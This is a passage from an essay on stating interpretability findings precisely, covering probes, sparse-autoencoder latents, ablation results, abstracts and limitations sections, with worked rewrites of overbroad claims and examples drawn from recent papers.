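> At layer 12 of Model M, a logistic-regression probe separates legal passages from other formal passages with 91% accuracy on new sources, compared with 57% for control labels. No experiment tested whether later layers use this information.

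The new version replaces "understands" with what the probe did, and readers can see from "other formal passages" that formality alone can't explain the score. If authors want a shorter verb such as "represents", they can define it once. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does this in a glossary, where each definition covers only what a particular test supports.

The second sentence is the causal claim "Latent 4,217 drives legal wording." Using the entries in the table, it becomes:

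> Setting latent 4,217 of dictionary D1 to zero lowers the share of legal terms in Model M's business letters from 9% to 4%. Edits of the same length in random directions lower it to 8% on average. Three of five retrained dictionaries contain a latent with a similar effect.

This version is longer, but a reader can repeat the experiment and see which part of the claim depends on the seed. It also omits the label "legal" for latent 4,217, because the latent was almost as active on academic papers as on contracts.

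The third sentence compares two dictionaries, and here there is a real example. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) introduce a dictionary whose units are small groups of directions instead of single ones. The overbroad version would be "Subspace dictionaries find better features than ordinary SAEs." Their results support this one:

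> We compared subspace dictionaries with three ordinary types on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 directions, about 120 active values per token and 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. The subspace dictionaries had a full absorption rate of 8.7% on first letters, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary type (averages over three seeds). But they preserved slightly less of the model's predictions (98.7% compared with 99.7%) and had lower scores for automatic descriptions (83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4%).

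"Better" could have meant any of these measures, and the new dictionaries are worse on two of them. Dalili and Mahdavi mention the poorer reconstruction in their abstract, but not the lower description scores. Adding the scores would take only a few words and would help anyone who plans to label the units automatically.

### Title, abstract and limitations

A title can't list every condition, but it can avoid claiming more than the experiments support. "Model M Has a Feature for Legal Language" claims that the model has its own unit for law. "A Dictionary Latent That Affects Legal Wording in Model M" is hardly longer, and the evidence supports it. Labels for latents need the same care. An online *Case Study* by Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a latent labelled "deception". Evidence from one layer of one model supports only the claim that this direction is active on certain inputs.

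The abstract should contain the main number, the conditions that the researchers varied, and the failure that limits the claim most. Lin and Liu would add whether the claim is causal and which assumptions it needs. For latent 4,217, three sentences are enough:

> Setting one latent to zero more than halves the share of legal terms in Model M's business letters. The effect recurs in three of five retrained dictionaries. The latent also activates on formal text that isn't legal, so it may not be specific to law.

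The limitations section should separate what nobody tested, what failed, and what was tested without a conclusive answer. "The latent may not generalise to other domains" could mean that nobody tested other domains or that the test failed, and a reader deciding whether to run that test needs to know which. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies whether language models can report changes to their own activations, gives an example of an inconclusive test. It counts a negative result as uninformative if the method also fails on a case where the answer is known to be positive. When asked which layer had changed, the models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 trials, and the paper treats this as refusal, not as evidence that they couldn't tell.

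| Status | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Not tested | "No experiment covered Spanish legal text." |
| Tested, but uninformative | "Dictionary D7 has no counterpart, but it also lacks latents that recur in every other run, so its training probably failed." |
| Tested and failed | "The latent is almost as active on academic papers as on contracts." |
| Not applicable | "This claim concerns dictionary D1 only, so it doesn't require the latent to recur." |

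A summary score can hide these distinctions. Mechanistic Validity rates SAE features on six criteria for whether interventions have predictable effects. Two are rated "partial", two "not tested", one "variable" and one "unknown". The overall verdict is "weak", although no criterion has that rating. Someone who saw only the verdict would probably assume that the features had done badly on tests that nobody had run.

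### Objections to conditional wording

A finding about one latent, in one dictionary, on 200 letters is just as narrow if the paper leaves those conditions out. Some researchers may feel that such a finding is too narrow to be useful, and in some cases they're right. Stating the conditions lets readers see how narrow it is, and also makes results easier to combine. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. If the first two papers had tied their claims to their methods, readers might have seen this earlier.

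The objection is fair when applied to long lists of conditions that don't show which ones matter. Repeating the seed, corpus and replacement value in every sentence tires readers and doesn't help them decide whether the result applies to their own model. It is better to put the full list in one table and state the main result with only the conditions that changed it, or that the authors think could change it.

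The time and computing power needed for the checks are a practical concern, especially for small groups. Most of the reporting list requires no new experiments, because the researchers already know which token, seed and selection rule they used. Some of the experiments are also quick. According to Noël, testing whether two existing dictionaries pick the same tokens takes one GPU and an afternoon. Training six small dictionaries for one model took about four hours on a consumer GPU.

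Retraining a large dictionary takes more compute, though perhaps less than people expect. Song and colleagues find that two or three runs give a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC, and that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary processor. Running the language model to produce activations can take up much of the training time. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that this step took about 25 times as long as training their dictionary on the same activations. Training a second seed on those activations at the same time would add only about 4% to the total. However, they timed a run of the whole model. Stopping at layer 8 of 32, where they read the activations, would shorten the first run and raise the 4% to perhaps 14%.

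Some groups can't retrain the dictionary, for instance because it has 34 million latents or because its builders released only the weights. They can limit the claim to that dictionary and list new seeds as "not tested". Song and colleagues accept this for one-off applied projects, where longer training may be a better use of the budget.

The last objection is that a dictionary is a tool, so it only has to work for its task. If a company wants less legal jargon in its letters and removing latent 4,217 does that, it hardly matters whether the latent appears again when the dictionary is trained with another seed. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its role is wrong.

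But usefulness also depends on the conditions and the available alternatives. In a benchmark that Joshi and colleagues discuss, researchers steered a chatbot towards a chosen language. Directions computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while those computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, partly because dictionaries existed for only some of them, so the result compares two complete procedures and can't isolate the effect of the dictionary. A claim of usefulness therefore needs to include the task, the layer and the best simple alternative. Joshi and colleagues add that success on one measure doesn't show when a method will keep working in new settings. Predicting that requires knowing why the method works, which brings back the causal questions that the practical approach was meant to avoid.

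A narrow claim is enough in at least three situations. First, during exploration, a latent from a single run can suggest a hypothesis, as long as the paper presents it as one. Second, when a specific dictionary will be deployed, as in a monitoring system, results from other seeds matter less. Third, a single case can refute a general claim. For example, the "coffee" latent that responded to "coffin" shows that automatic descriptions can be wrong.

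Researchers need more than a narrow claim when they recommend a training method to others, report that a model lacks a concept, or assure a regulator that a model will behave safely on untried inputs. These claims cover seeds, dictionaries or inputs other than the ones the researchers used, so they have to test some of those others or withdraw that part of the claim.
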